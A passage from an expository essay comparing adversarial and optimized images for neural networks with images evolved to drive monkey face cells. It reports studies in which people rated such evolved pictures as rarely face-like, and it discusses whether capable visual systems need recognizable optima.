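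People can also change their answers when images are altered by the much smaller distances used to rank robust networks. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) includes a human evaluation in which people also misclassified some of the attacked images that fool the best models. Fort had made a similar claim about individual images. A network would need to keep labels that people no longer give to get a perfect score on such a benchmark, as the robust networks often did with the altered MNIST digits.

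### Images made for face cells

All these tests assume that a system with the right concept would have recognizable optima. One can examine this assumption in monkeys, which recognize faces well. Their visual cortex contains face cells, which fire more strongly at faces than at other objects. *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features* (Bardon, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) studies images optimized to make such cells fire.

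The researchers could not compute a gradient through a monkey's brain, so they used a genetic algorithm. They showed the monkey pictures from an image generator and used electrodes to record how strongly a cell, or a small group of neighbouring cells, responded. The algorithm kept the pictures that caused the strongest responses, combined and varied them, and repeated the process. The search started from noise, and the generator could draw many things besides realistic objects.

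The resulting pictures drove face cells about as strongly as photographs of faces did, and sometimes more strongly. One cell fired about 26 times a second above its resting rate for human faces and 64 times for the pictures evolved for it. The researchers showed people 39 pictures evolved for face cells and 47 evolved for other cells, along with photographs. At least 25 people judged each picture in each of six experiments. The table gives the results of two of these experiments.

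| Pictures | People who said there was a face | Average rating as a face, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
| Faces redrawn by the image generator | 84% | 3.1 |
| Evolved for face cells | 19% | 1.6 |
| Evolved for other cells | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of other objects | 5% | 1.2 |

The generator's style can't explain the low scores, because people still recognized most faces that it had redrawn. When people described the pictures evolved for face cells in one word of their choice, they wrote "monkey" 14% of the time and "face" 4% of the time. When they were asked to click on the mouth, their clicks were much more scattered than on photographs of faces. Still, they associated these pictures with faces slightly more often than they did pictures evolved for other cells.

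On ordinary images, the same face cells tended to fire more strongly the more face-like people found the picture (the average correlation was 0.44), and a weaker link held even among pictures without faces. The optimized pictures did not fit this pattern. Bardon and colleagues conclude that face cells respond to visual features that usually go with faces, rather than to faces as such. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* supports this with photographs of objects that happen to resemble faces. The cells responded mainly to parts of the objects, such as the dark holes in a leather belt, whether or not the parts were arranged like a face.

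A unit in a capable visual system need not have a recognizable optimum. Monkeys recognize faces well, yet only 19% of people took the optimum of a monkey face cell for a face. Critics would probably count the same result against a network. The comparison applies better to a unit inside a network than to a class score. Class scores determine a classifier's answer, so a confident "dog" for something that isn't a dog is a mistake by definition. A face cell is one of many, and Bardon and colleagues note that the concept of a face may be present only in the activity of a whole population. They also tested pictures made for monkey cells on people, and monkeys might see the pictures differently.

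No one has tested people with a search as thorough as those used on networks. Researchers can't compute the gradient of a person's confidence that a picture shows a dog, or make a human metamer by optimizing an image to match the visual cortex's response to another image. Gaziv and colleagues came closest by using robust networks as stand-ins, and they found many image changes that affect people, who had seemed immune to them. A direct search on people might find more, including pictures that one person confidently calls a dog and everyone else finds meaningless.
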